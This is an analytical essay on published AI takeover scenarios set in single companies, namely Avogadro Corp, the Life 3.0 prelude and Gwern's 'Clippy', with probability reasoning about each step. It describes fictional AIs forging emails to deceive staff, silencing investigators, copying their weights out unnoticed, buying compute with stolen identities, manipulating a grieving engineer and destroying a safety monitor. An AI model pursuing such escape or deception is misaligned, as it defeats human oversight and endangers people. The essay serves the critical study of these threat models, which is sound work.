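# Published AI takeover scenarios that run through a single company

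## What a single-company takeover scenario is and how its steps can be judged

An AI takeover scenario is a detailed account of how an artificial intelligence system might gain power over people who never meant to give it any. Writers have published such accounts as novels, blog posts, book chapters and forecasts. In several of the best known, one software firm or AI laboratory builds the dangerous system, which gains power inside the firm or through it. These single-company scenarios include William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), the prelude to Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Gwern Branwen's "Clippy", the stories of the fictional firms Magma and OpenEye, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), and the story of Sable, an invented model in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

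A few terms recur in all of these scenarios. A trained model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Whoever holds the file and has enough suitable computers can run the model. In *AI 2027* the file takes up several terabytes on a guarded server, and Chinese intelligence services plan to steal it. Exfiltration is copying weights out of a developer's systems without permission, whether a spy or the model itself does it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before a public release and sometimes without one. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Developers write down the goals they intend but, as AI Futures Project stresses, can only guess from the model's behaviour whether training instilled them. A decisive lead, which strategists usually call a "decisive strategic advantage",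 is an edge so large that no rival or government could stop whoever holds it.

### Scenario, forecast and fiction

A scenario describes one possible sequence of events in detail. Its author may think the sequence is likely, or only that it is worth preparing for. A forecast gives a probability or a date for an outcome, so that someone can score it later. A novel has to hold the reader's interest and doesn't need to give a probability or a date.

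Planners tend to write scenarios in sets. CFG, a European think tank, chose AI scenarios that were diverse as well as plausible so that officials could test a policy against several futures. No single scenario has to be probable for this to work. CFG contrasts such sets, including the oil company Shell's energy scenarios, with a single long vignette that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026. Kokotajlo later led *AI 2027*, which also follows a single storyline, except for a fork near the end.

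*AI 2027* mixes predictions with details its makers thought unlikely, and they are fairly open about this. They call it their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), team member Eli Lifland said they wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions (timing, whether the AI is misaligned, and how far the government gets involved) but had to fill in details they knew to be unlikely. For example, they gave the AIs one specific set of final goals, which Lifland recalled thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, April 2027 in the story is the last point that the team regards as anywhere close to a robust prediction. By then, an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen its weights, but the takeover has not yet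 happened.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step also makes a scenario run too smoothly, and usually too fast. AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each is left out of the story because it will probably not happen, but if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%. Lifland made the same point with a 3% monthly chance of something wild, which comes to about 52% over two years. This effect is one reason the team's most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI was 2027 while their median estimates were later.

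Reviewers disagree about how to classify *AI 2027*. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it twice, once as a scenario forecast and once as speculative fiction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The label probably matters less than knowing which claims an author endorses, and that varies a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, offer only the ending of the Sable story as a prediction.

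### Three routes to power

The published stories use three routes, and each has its own weak points.

In one route, as in "Clippy", the model's weights are copied to computers that the developer does not control, and the model runs there. A person or an AI has to copy a very large file without setting off an alarm, find machines powerful enough to run the model, and keep paying for those machines or stay hidden on them. When a model does all of this without human help, it is called autonomous replication.

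In a second route, the AI remains on its developer's machines and acts through the developer by writing code, running experiments, advising managers and helping to train its successor. The Magma and OpenEye stories work this way, as does most of *AI 2027*. The AI does not need to steal computers, because the company supplies the best ones available. It needs the people around it to keep trusting it, or at least to keep using it. A reader asked Kokotajlo why the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* does not fight back once its developer catches it. Part of his answer, which AI Futures Project reprinted, was that trying to escape the data centres earlier would have been "a super risky strategy".

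The remaining route is through the company's product. Customers run the model or connect their own systems to it, which brings it into places its developer never enters. Sable spreads this way. This route requires no break-ins, but a developer that serves its customers from its own data centres can cut them all off at once.

A scenario can combine routes. Late in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that has taken over research inside the company is also deployed across the government. An AI blocked on one route might also try another, which affects the arithmetic below.

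### Why detail persuades more than it should

The claim "a tired engineer misconfigures a server, and the model escapes" cannot be more probable than "the model escapes", even though the added cause makes it sound better. Every future in which both things happen is also one in which the model escapes. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break it.

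Their best-known test describes Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist, so the experimenters reworded the option for another group of 75 to say she was a teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. In that group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When a further group was asked to choose a $10 bet, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Training helped somewhat, though 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

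In a less famous experiment from the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion plus the suspension. No individual forecaster gave contradictory estimates, because each saw only one version. Similarly, a reader of a takeover story sees the version with the causes filled in and never estimates the probability of the outcome alone.

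Tversky and Kahneman suspected that when people are given a cause and its effect, they are drawn towards judging how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened. That probability is higher than the chance of both happening, so their estimates are too high. The error was less common when people estimated counts instead of percentages. In a question about heart attacks among men of different ages, 65% of respondents who answered in percentages rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts. The share fell to 25% when the experimenters asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% when respondents also estimated the number of older men first. For takeover scenarios, this suggests picturing 100 futures in which a company builds a very capable model, then asking in how many of them the weights get out, and in how many of those the model finds machines to run on.

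Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to provoke the error, and they warned that the results do not measure how common it is elsewhere. A bias towards detailed stories also does not make any given story false. They described an opposite bias as well, in which thinking in scenarios makes a plan built from likely steps seem more likely to succeed, and makes a careful plan seem less likely to fail, because its failure can happen in many separately unlikely ways. Both points apply to a takeover story, which describes an AI carrying out a plan with many steps and a company's safeguards failing, since those safeguards could also fail in ways that nobody has written a story about.

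### Multiplying the steps

If a scenario needs ten steps and each has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. At 0.9 per step, the result is about 0.35. If there are three independent routes of ten steps each, at 0.8 per step, each route fails with probability 0.89 and all three fail with probability 0.71, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.29.

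| Probability of each step | One route of ten steps | At least one of three independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Small changes in the probability guessed for each step move the overall estimate from negligible to nearly certain, and few people can tell a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.9 for an event without precedent.

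Marcus used this kind of calculation against *AI 2027*. He supposed eight critical conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. This gave a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. The multiplication is correct, but he assumed the 5% figure, and the result is the probability that the whole scenario happens as told and on time. By his own account, a late step would often delay the outcome rather than prevent it.

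Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. According to the entry, the low starting estimate may have been reasonable, but Silver was wrong to estimate the last stages as if Trump were still the candidate he had seemed in August, because passing the first four would show that he was stronger than Silver's model had assumed.

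The same holds for a misaligned model. If it has already copied itself out of a well-defended company unnoticed, it is probably more capable, or the defences are weaker, than anyone thought, so the estimate of its chance at the next step should go up. In a toy calculation, suppose the model is equally likely to be strong, passing each step with probability 0.95, or weak, passing each with probability 0.65. Its average chance per step is 0.8, which would give a 0.11 chance of passing all ten steps if they were independent. The chance is instead about 0.31, because nearly all the successes come from the case where the model is strong.

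Arbital lists two further faults. People overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage, so they treat some steps as necessary when they aren't. This is a bigger problem if the AI can switch routes. People also give middling probabilities when they are unsure, so anyone can push the overall probability towards zero by dividing the story into more steps.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason this way at all seems too strong. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious case, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, that businesses estimate sales step by step with fair success, and that listing the steps forces people to think about them. He conceded that it is hard to imagine an unlikely success vividly enough to update on it. Kaufman is right about the mathematics, since multiplying properly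 conditional probabilities is correct, and Yudkowsky has a point about the people who supply the numbers. Yudkowsky had himself warned in *Conjunction Fallacy* that adding detail can make a prediction more plausible while making it less probable.

Correlation raises the AI's chance of completing any one route, but it also reduces the benefit of having three, because the routes can fail together. All of them need a capable model with the wrong goals, so they all fail if the developer avoids building one. If the three routes share the first five of their ten steps, and each step again has a 0.8 chance of success and is otherwise independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds drops from 0.29 to 0.23.

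### Four verdicts on a step

The totals depend heavily on the inputs, so it is more useful to ask what supports each step and whether the step is necessary for the outcome or only for the plot. Each step can then be given one of four verdicts.

A step is *observed* if somebody has recorded it happening, in ordinary use or in a test. This label applies only to the conditions under which the step was recorded. For example, a model copying a file in a laboratory exercise is not evidence that it could do so when the server is guarded. Marcus, otherwise hostile to *AI 2027*, accepted its error-prone AI agents of mid-2025 for roughly this reason, since such agents more or less existed when he wrote.

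A step is *argued for* if its author or someone else gives a reason to expect it other than that it fits the plot, and *disputed* if informed critics have given reasons against it. The decisive lead is disputed. AI Futures Project argues that AI-driven research will move so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability. Inference Magazine doubts that the gap will grow so large so soon, and that it would override the existing balance of military power.

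A step is *unexamined* if the outcome depends on it and the scenario contains no argument for it. These steps are easy to miss because they are often things that don't happen. For example, nobody checks the bill for the computers, or no rival firm has a model nearly as good.

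## Two early stories: Avogadro Corp and the prelude to Life 3.0

William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* begins with an argument about servers. At Avogadro, a thinly disguised Google, a developer named David Ryan leads a team building an add-on for the company's email service. The add-on, ELOPe (Email Language Optimization Project), uses past messages between a sender and a recipient to suggest wording that is more likely to get the sender what they want. According to a 2014 review on Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker's website, the pilot version worked even on members of the ELOPe team, who knew that the software had reworked what they were reading.

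ELOPe uses so much computing power that the executive in charge of email fears for the reliability of the whole service and threatens to remove the project from his servers. Wayland (2012), reviewing the book for the Libertarian Futurist Society, gives the deadline as two weeks. Ryan can't make the software faster in that time, but ELOPe is very good at persuading people. In one all-night session, he gives it access to all of Avogadro's internal email and sets it the goal of defending and advancing its own project by silently changing what employees write to each other.

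### What ELOPe gets by email

Other divisions soon hand over 5,000 servers. In Hertling's own summary of the plot, the team also gets extra programmers, and everyone is delighted until they notice that the software is redirecting company funds and reassigning staff. ELOPe persuades developers to connect it to more of the company's systems. One connection is a bridge that takes requests by email and returns web pages by email, so a program that only has email can reach the web.

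Hertling (2013) explained in a blog post how a forged decision could survive questioning. Suppose a manager is about to go on holiday. ELOPe writes to an employee in the manager's name, describes a decision the manager has supposedly made, and asks the employee to handle any questions. Everyone else receives an announcement naming that employee as the contact. The manager is away and can't deny making the decision, and colleagues with doubts talk to a real person who believes it is genuine.

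ELOPe protects itself in much the same way. It locks people who look too closely out of their accounts or sends them on pointless errands, and Portland Book Review's *Entertaining and Thrilling* mentions murder. It orders upgrades to Avogadro's floating data centres, and then remote-controlled weapons to guard them. It uses fake press releases to manipulate other companies and even governments. Avogadro's revenue rises, which pays for more computing and gives its managers little reason to complain.

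Gene Keyes, an employee who distrusts computers, puts the evidence together from paper print-outs, which ELOPe cannot edit. He finds one discrepancy after another during the company's two-week holiday shutdown. By then Ryan has tried to remove his code and failed. ELOPe gathers its servers, staff and weapons while still inside the company, and only later spreads beyond Avogadro's machines. The ending is surprisingly mild, with peace and stability seeming to increase once ELOPe is out in the world, as Wayland notes. In the sequel, set ten years later, ELOPe's existence is still secret and Avogadro's chief executive has been installed as president of the United States, according to Fourmilab.

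### What Hertling had to make up

Hertling worked as a programmer at Hewlett-Packard and meant the technology to be realistic. In the 2013 post he marked the armed robots, the email-to-web bridge and an underground data centre as real, and the floating data centres as research, since Google had filed for a patent on them in 2007. He also marked decision-making by email as real, because between 2003 and 2011 everyone he dealt with at his company worked somewhere else and many decisions reached him by email. Google employees who had read the book told him that their company was different, because people there sat close together and settled much more in person. This is a fair objection to the plot, since a forged decision is much easier to expose when colleagues talk face to face.

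Hertling labelled only the language optimisation, the skill on which everything else depends, "Made Up". He quoted an analysis by Jacob Perkins, chief technology officer of Weotta, who had divided ELOPe's job into finding the topic of a message, learning which past messages got good results, and generating new text. Off-the-shelf software could help with the first and third tasks. For the second, Perkins could suggest only huge amounts of training data checked by people. He also thought one language model would not be enough, because people respond to different things. With N topics and an average of M groups of similar people per topic, ELOPe would need N × M models. A hundred topics with 20 groups each would mean 2,000 models, which explains why ELOPe needs so many servers.

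ELOPe's central skill, adapting messages to their recipients, is now the most ordinary part of the book. A single large language model can write about any topic, and it can adapt to a recipient if someone pastes in that person's earlier messages. In an endorsement on Hertling's website, the investor Brad Feld expected the issues in the novel to affect us "by 2015, if not sooner", which was a little too early for this skill.

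Security people seem to have liked the rest. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, wrote that ELOPe relies entirely on social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money) of a kind most security professionals have seen. He thought the novel got its cybersecurity details right but didn't recommend it for the hall of fame he was reviewing it for. Fourmilab also found a takeover by email plausible. The review *Avogadro Corp: The Singularity Already Exists!* (2012) praised the step-by-step account of how the AI comes about but called the AI's access to weapons "plausible yet almost too easy".

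I think the largest gap is between improving an email and running a campaign. To get from "defend this project" to armed barges, ELOPe has to work out that people might switch it off, that the hardware needs guarding, and that weapons would help. Howitt enjoyed that the book doesn't explain how ELOPe becomes self-aware. That is a reasonable choice in a thriller, but it leaves the step unexamined. Wayland reads Hertling as treating intelligence as the natural result of connecting enough computers, which is also an assumption.

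### How the Omega Team makes its money

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a non-fiction book about the future of AI by an MIT physicist, opens with a short story in which people start the takeover deliberately. *Nautilus* magazine printed the story separately as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). It follows the Omega Team, a research group inside a larger company. The company's chief executive picked the team's members for their idealism as well as their talent, and they believe that someone worse will build advanced AI if they don't. Most of their colleagues think they are harmless dreamers.

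The Omegas start their AI, Prometheus, at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, on a computer cluster with no internet connection. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, and by two in the afternoon version 5.0 has far exceeded their benchmarks. That evening they put version 10.0 to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks such as transcribing audio or labelling images. Prometheus can do about half of the task types acceptably. For each of these it writes a small separate program, which the Omegas run on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division, using thousands of accounts opened under invented names.

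Every dollar spent on the cloud brings back more than two from the marketplace, usually about eight hours later. The money therefore doubles three times a day, growing by about 9% an hour. The Omegas stop at about $1 million a day because more would attract attention. The prelude doesn't give a starting sum, but the figures are consistent. The 48 hours from Friday evening to Sunday evening allow six doublings, a factor of 64, so a little over $5,000 would grow to about $330,000. Spending that sum every eight hours and getting back double would then give a profit of about $1 million a day. It is less convincing that Amazon doesn't notice, since with 5,000 accounts, each invented person would be earning $200 a day from small chores, all starting on the same weekend.

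The Omegas' security specialist talks them out of making computer games their next product. They think that Prometheus could make a game in a day for $1 million and that it might bring in $250 million in a week, a return of about 3% an hour. But a game needs full access to the player's computer, and nobody on the team can be sure what a complicated program written by Prometheus would do there. The chores are safer because the Omegas can run each program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no network connection. They put in one audio file, take out one text document, then wipe the memory and reinstall the program.

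They choose films instead, because a film is only a file to watch. A website of animated series opens the following Friday at 49 cents an episode, with the first one free. It takes in $10 million a day within a month, then overtakes Netflix and reaches over $100 million a day after three months. Growth has slowed a great deal by this point, to a doubling about every 18 days, but at 49 cents each, $100 million still means more than 200 million paid episodes a day.

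The profits pay for data centres around the world, owned by shell companies and run by staff who think they are managing an ordinary cloud business. Prometheus writes research reports, which the Omegas give to hired engineers, presenting them as the work of colleagues at other sites. Within two years this work produces better computer hardware than anyone else has, and the Omegas keep it for Prometheus. Start-ups they secretly control bring out new batteries, solar panels and drugs.

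The Omegas take political power last. Within a year of starting Prometheus, they add free news channels without advertising. They first try to earn viewers' trust, and about two years after the start they begin to persuade them. The channels promote democracy, free trade, open borders, and cuts to taxes and military spending, a programme meant to weaken every existing centre of power. Omega companies pay for schools and clinics and hire people who have lost their jobs. Parties that support the programme win landslides with candidates Prometheus has selected, and coups or uprisings remove the few dictators who hold out. An alliance of Omega companies gradually takes over the work of governments.

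### The version in which Prometheus gets out

In the prelude, the Omegas remain in charge to the end. Chapter 4 returns to the story under the heading "Prometheus Takes Over the World", in a version that the study guide SuperSummary describes as more sinister. Tegmark argues that Prometheus would have a reason to escape whatever its goal was, because its slow human guards would delay its work. He compares it to an adult locked in a cell by small children. In one version of the escape, Prometheus identifies a recently widowed team member as the easiest to manipulate. It appears to him on a screen as his dead wife and persuades him to break the team's rules.

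The precautions in the prelude are mostly about code: no internet connection, no games, and no robot factories that Prometheus could control directly. The Omegas don't restrict its advice in the same way. Prometheus plans the growth of the business, designs the data centres in detail, chooses the politicians, and tells the Omegas whom to bribe. They treat it as an oracle, even though they don't know how its goals will change as it improves itself. If those goals had gone wrong, Prometheus might not have needed to escape, since the Omegas were already carrying out its plans.

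### Who is in control, and why nobody stops it

Ryan loses control of ELOPe almost at once without knowing it, while the Omegas can still, at least formally, refuse what Prometheus suggests. Strictly speaking, the prelude describes a takeover by a few people who own an AI. Impett's *Prometheus Wired* likewise describes the result as a world state run by the computer's company.

The two stories also differ in where the computing power comes from. ELOPe takes servers from the company that runs it, so its growth shows up in the budgets of employees who want those servers back. The Omegas rent servers from Amazon with money they have earned, then build their own data centres, so nobody outside the team runs short of budget.

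Both stories explain why nobody intervenes, which some later scenarios fail to do. ELOPe controls the channel that employees would use to raise the alarm, and it acts while many of them are on holiday. The Omegas use cover stories, inventing film producers in places that few journalists will visit, such as Yakutsk, and hiring real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. Some people do suspect that the Omegas have a powerful AI, but a disinformation campaign dispels the suspicion. In both stories, the people best placed to ask questions are also doing well financially, which makes them less likely to ask.

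The cover stories have to convince banks, tax offices, intelligence agencies and thousands of employees for years, though, and a single defector from the Omega Team would end the plan. In the story no one defects, and the only explanation is that the chief executive chose his people carefully.

Readers of the prelude have disagreed more about its ending than its mechanics. In *Book Review*, the blogger pluteski found the story so plausible that it seemed "frighteningly inevitable", but thought the rest of the book much worse. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) called the new order "a bureaucrat's idea of a vastly better place". The story later seemed close enough to real laboratories that Thompson (2023) republished it in *AGI achieved internally* with OpenAI or Google DeepMind in place of the Omegas.

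### What looks ordinary now

Language models now transcribe recordings, label images and write descriptions, so the Omegas' first source of income would no longer require a superintelligence. In the story, they double their money because they alone can do the work at that price. The same work would no longer make them rich, because Amazon's customers could buy it directly from any of several AI companies. Researchers have since tested whether models can obtain money and computers by themselves, but Prometheus never has to do this, because people open its accounts and pay its bills.

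ELOPe's emails are ordinary too, and human criminals commit the same kind of fraud every day. But the plot still depends on one developer being able to change the whole company's email system overnight without a second person's approval, and on ELOPe getting its way in almost every exchange with people who could check by phone.

The account of Prometheus's first Friday relies on the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. That argument is a reason to expect improvement, but not ten versions by nightfall on the same computers.

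The political ending has the least support. Tegmark offers one calculation for it. Before Prometheus, the poorer half of humanity received about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas could win these people's votes with a modest share of their profits. World output was roughly $80 trillion in 2017, so doubling the income of the poorer half would have cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The media company takes in $100 million a day, or about $37 billion a year. The Omegas would need nearly ninety times as much, so the election victories depend on the technology boom, which requires Prometheus to be right about new physics, batteries and cancer drugs almost every time.

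## Gwern's "Clippy": a leaked model that buys cloud computing

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, a model copies itself out of the company that trained it. Within a day or two it is opening its own accounts and paying its own bills, which Prometheus relied on people to do. Gwern first posted the story on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He wanted readers to picture a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from unremarkable to unstoppable within days, using only effects that machine-learning researchers already knew. He recommends the story as a fictional treatment of the subject in his essay *Scaling hypothesis*, which is about the idea that neural networks keep gaining abilities as they grow and train with more computing.

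The model's nickname, Clippy, refers to both Microsoft Office's old paperclip assistant and a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Gwern marks time in the story with a clock that starts at one second.

### From one second to one day

A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology firm, starts another run of an experiment called HQU because a reviewer of his paper wants error bars. HQU is a program that designs learning programs. Its outer loop generates candidates, tries them in simulated games and keeps the ones that earn the most reward (a score). The candidates begin as random operations and gradually evolve into neural networks with the usual training methods.

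The run is small by MoogleBook's standards. An international agreement, the Taipei Entente, requires developers to report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). This limit is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. It dates from an incident with an AI called FluttershAI, whose training probably took more than 75,000 petaflop-days. A reportable run needs a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, which would make the researcher miss his deadline for answering the reviewer.

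After one minute he leaves for the bars, expecting the job to finish by the next afternoon. After an hour HQU is doing unusually well. Gwern suggests several possible causes without picking one, including a lucky design choice and a faulty chip that gave the program extra resources. By now HQU has also learned from many tasks that taking control of its surroundings usually helps.

At 3 a.m. on the first night, with nobody watching, HQU suddenly masters a whole class of tasks, and the change makes only a small bump in the logs. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It understands that software calculates its reward on computers like the ones it runs on. Researchers in the story had expected this to require a model at least a hundred times larger than the largest in existence.

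Part of HQU's training is predicting text, which it does by working out who is speaking and what they want. One text is a dialogue with Clippy, an evil AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. While playing Clippy, HQU notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own, and it gives the idea "I am Clippy" a probability of about 0.001%. It then imagines Clippy seizing the computers that calculate its reward, raising the score enormously, and taking over the world so that nobody can interfere. A reward that large can outweigh its low probability. If it were ten million times the ordinary reward, a 0.001% chance of it would still be worth a hundred ordinary rewards.

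HQU starts to favour actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and counts those actions as evidence that it is Clippy. Its estimate of the probability that it is Clippy reaches 0.1% and rises by one unit of log odds an hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, the estimate would take about seven more hours to reach 50%. HQU then finds a quicker way to settle the question. A safe AI would not break out, so breaking out would make it almost certain that HQU is Clippy.

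HQU's training includes live websites because outdated copies would be poor practice for an AI meant to use the web. HQU breaks into an outside machine through a badly built site and copies all 50 terabytes of its own weights there. The transfer doesn't set off the firm's alarms because 50 terabytes is a small amount of data at MoogleBook. HQU scores zero on its assigned task, but the firm has no auditor who might notice the odd result.

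### One week

Clippy, as Gwern now calls it, runs very slowly on the borrowed machine and can't tell whether anyone has noticed the escape. It would do better to hide for years if nobody has, but otherwise its only copy may not survive the day. It decides to act quickly, which Gwern calls the biggest mistake it will ever make, though an understandable one.

On Friday Clippy exploits an error in a new cryptocurrency to create coins for itself, then sells them. Traders find the error on Saturday, but by then Clippy has its money and is buying all the cloud capacity it can find. It passes the providers' identity checks with stolen credentials, human intermediaries and computer-generated faces. By Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour out of several hundred million dollars, a rate at which $300 million lasts six hours. Renting so much capacity so quickly may not be possible in practice, but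 in the plot Clippy needs the rented machines only until it no longer has to pay.

Clippy uses the cloud computing it buys to search for a flaw in widely used software, finds one, and spreads to about a billion internet-connected devices. Most of these devices run small, specialised versions of the model, and larger versions coordinate them. On Monday some of the copies discredit the security and AI researchers who have begun to study the outbreak, then start radicalising everyone else online.

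LevAIthan, a model at a national laboratory, could still raise the alarm. It is about a hundred times as big as HQU and designed for safety. It consists of many sub-models, each less capable than a person, which communicate in text that people can read and audit. Its builders randomly swap sub-models for humans or frozen models to block hidden messages. These checks make LevAIthan slow, and it takes most of Monday to conclude that its overseers should push "the big red button". The middle managers who read this only have the authority to rule out a false alarm, so they start a second run. Before it finishes, Clippy uses hijacked drones to set off the building's emergency systems, which cut LevAIthan's cables with explosives.

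On Tuesday Clippy gets into a secret supercomputer, while most of its devices train a successor a thousand times larger. On Wednesday people connect the hacks and the cloud bills with the new botnet. On Thursday they begin shutting down parts of the internet, and the successor, Clippy2, comes online. It can do nearly everything the best human brains can, and it uses nanomachines against humanity. The story's last headings, from one year to one century, have no text beneath them.

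Gwern's main calculation of Clippy's growth is correct. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each equivalent to at least eight ordinary devices, for a total of about 33,000 device-days. Half a billion devices running for seven days supply 3.5 billion device-days, about 107,000 times as much, which Gwern rounds to 100,000. LevAIthan, the largest earlier run, used 100 times as much computing as HQU, so Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much as LevAIthan. Gwern then says Clippy accounts for 90% of all the computing ever used for the largest runs, but his own formula, (k − 1)/k for a k-fold increase, gives 99.9%.

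### Jumps, memory and search

The night-time jump is an example of what researchers call grokking. For instance, a small network learning arithmetic may memorise its training examples, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly get those right too. Such experiments make a sudden gain credible, but they are little evidence for HQU gaining a concept of itself, because the networks in them found a rule for the task they were trained on.

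The scenario also requires HQU to retain what it learns between tasks. Developers usually fix a model's weights after training, so whatever it works out during one task is lost by the next unless someone stores it. HQU changes its own weights as it works and carries them into the next task. Without this, the idea that it might be Clippy would be lost when the task ended.

In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a commenter who had read many of the cited papers could not work out which part of HQU held the knowledge. An evolutionary search tries an enormous number of candidates and discards most of them. If each candidate learns about the world over a long series of tasks, the search would discard most of that learning too. The commenter also asked why, if computers in the story can run so many candidates of this quality, slightly simpler systems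 haven't "already eaten the world". Gwern writes that the final weights pass from one episode to the next, which deals with the memory problem, but the question about simpler systems is harder to answer.

The remaining idea is search, in which a game-playing program looks ahead by trying out moves in its model of the game. It plays better with more computing power because it can try more moves. Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times the computing power adds about 200 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is the chance of winning if there are no draws. For 200 points this is 76%, which Gwern rounds to 75%. The rented machines give Clippy over 100 times its earlier computing power, and the billion devices give it over 10,000 times.

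| Computing | Elo gain | Chance of winning, from 50% | Chance of winning, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 200 | 76% | 3% |
| 100 times | 400 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 600 | 97% | 24% |
| 10,000 times | 800 | 99% | 50% |

The last column, which is not from the story, shows how much the result depends on the starting point. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the odds of winning by about 3.2, so a model that is already an even match soon becomes dominant, while one that starts with a 1% chance needs 10,000 times the computing to reach an even chance. Elo also describes contests with fixed rules and a clear winner. Looking for software flaws is somewhat similar, because a program can test whether an attack works. Clippy has no comparable way to practice turning a whole population against itself.

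### Could it run on scattered machines?

An anonymous commenter who had written software for a supercomputer called it absurd that Clippy could move to scattered cloud machines and run at even 1/100,000 of its described performance. The commenter based this figure partly on communication delays. A message inside a supercomputer can arrive in under 100 nanoseconds, while one between cloud sites takes tens of milliseconds, at least 100,000 times longer.

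Gwern replied that most of Clippy's work consists of simulated games that machines can play separately. Volunteers had trained the Go program Leela Zero this way on their own computers. He cited a measured slowdown of about fivefold for training a small language model on volunteers' machines. He said Clippy could take over a supercomputer if scattered machines still proved too slow. The commenter conceded that neural networks were outside their field and that a hard takeoff might be possible even if they were right about the details.

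Gwern's answer works well for search, where each machine can explore separately and report back, but less well for training Clippy2. In the story, the devices need several hours to exchange each batch of updates, and Gwern admits that a botnet would normally take far too long to train such a large model. Clippy finishes in days because it has discovered a training method better than any humans have achieved, so this part of the plot goes beyond effects researchers already knew about.

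The same commenter, who worked professionally with the kind of cryptography behind Gwern's fictional currency, said that nobody would build a system with that error because the system would be hopelessly slow. Gwern said he chose the error deliberately, since cryptocurrencies are full of bad ideas that people deployed anyway. The commenter is probably right about this error, but the plot would work with any serious error in a valuable currency.

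### Why had nobody else done it first?

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a reply posted on LessWrong, criticizes Gwern's story for assuming a "single actor world" that leaves out other AI systems. The author argues that if a general model can find new software flaws, thousands of specialized models should have found them long before, and criminals would already have exploited them or security teams would have fixed them. The author applies the same argument to flawed currencies and to mass persuasion, which large companies have every reason to perfect. The author also thought the identity checks would be impossibly hard to pass, because providers ask for documents and in-person meetings.

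Commenters disagreed with most of this. One replied that general models often beat specialised ones, citing GPT-2, an early language model that set records on language tasks it had not been specially trained for. The critic had seen no large language model outperform small ones at specific tasks, but general models have since taken over most language and programming work. Another commenter pointed out that people who find software flaws often sell them to governments, which keep them secret, so a flaw can be known for years without anyone repairing it. Clippy could also set up a company and hire people to attend the meetings.

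The commenter who raised GPT-2 nevertheless agreed that one engineer was unlikely to train Clippy in a world without many specialised models of similar size. They thought the story would work only if regulation were holding larger models back. Gwern's Taipei agreement could do this. A limit on computing discourages law-abiding firms from large runs while researchers keep getting more out of small ones. The first dangerous model could therefore well come from a run just below the limit, though MoogleBook would not be the only firm working there.

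### Would HQU want to?

HQU behaves as a maximiser of expected reward, and everything later in the story depends on this. One commenter doubted that training would produce such a maximiser. Training strengthens whatever the model was doing when it received reward, and nobody had ever rewarded HQU for seizing a computer, so it might go on doing what had worked before. Gwern does give HQU a component that predicts the reward of imagined plans, but that component would have to make a sensible prediction for a plan unlike anything in its training.

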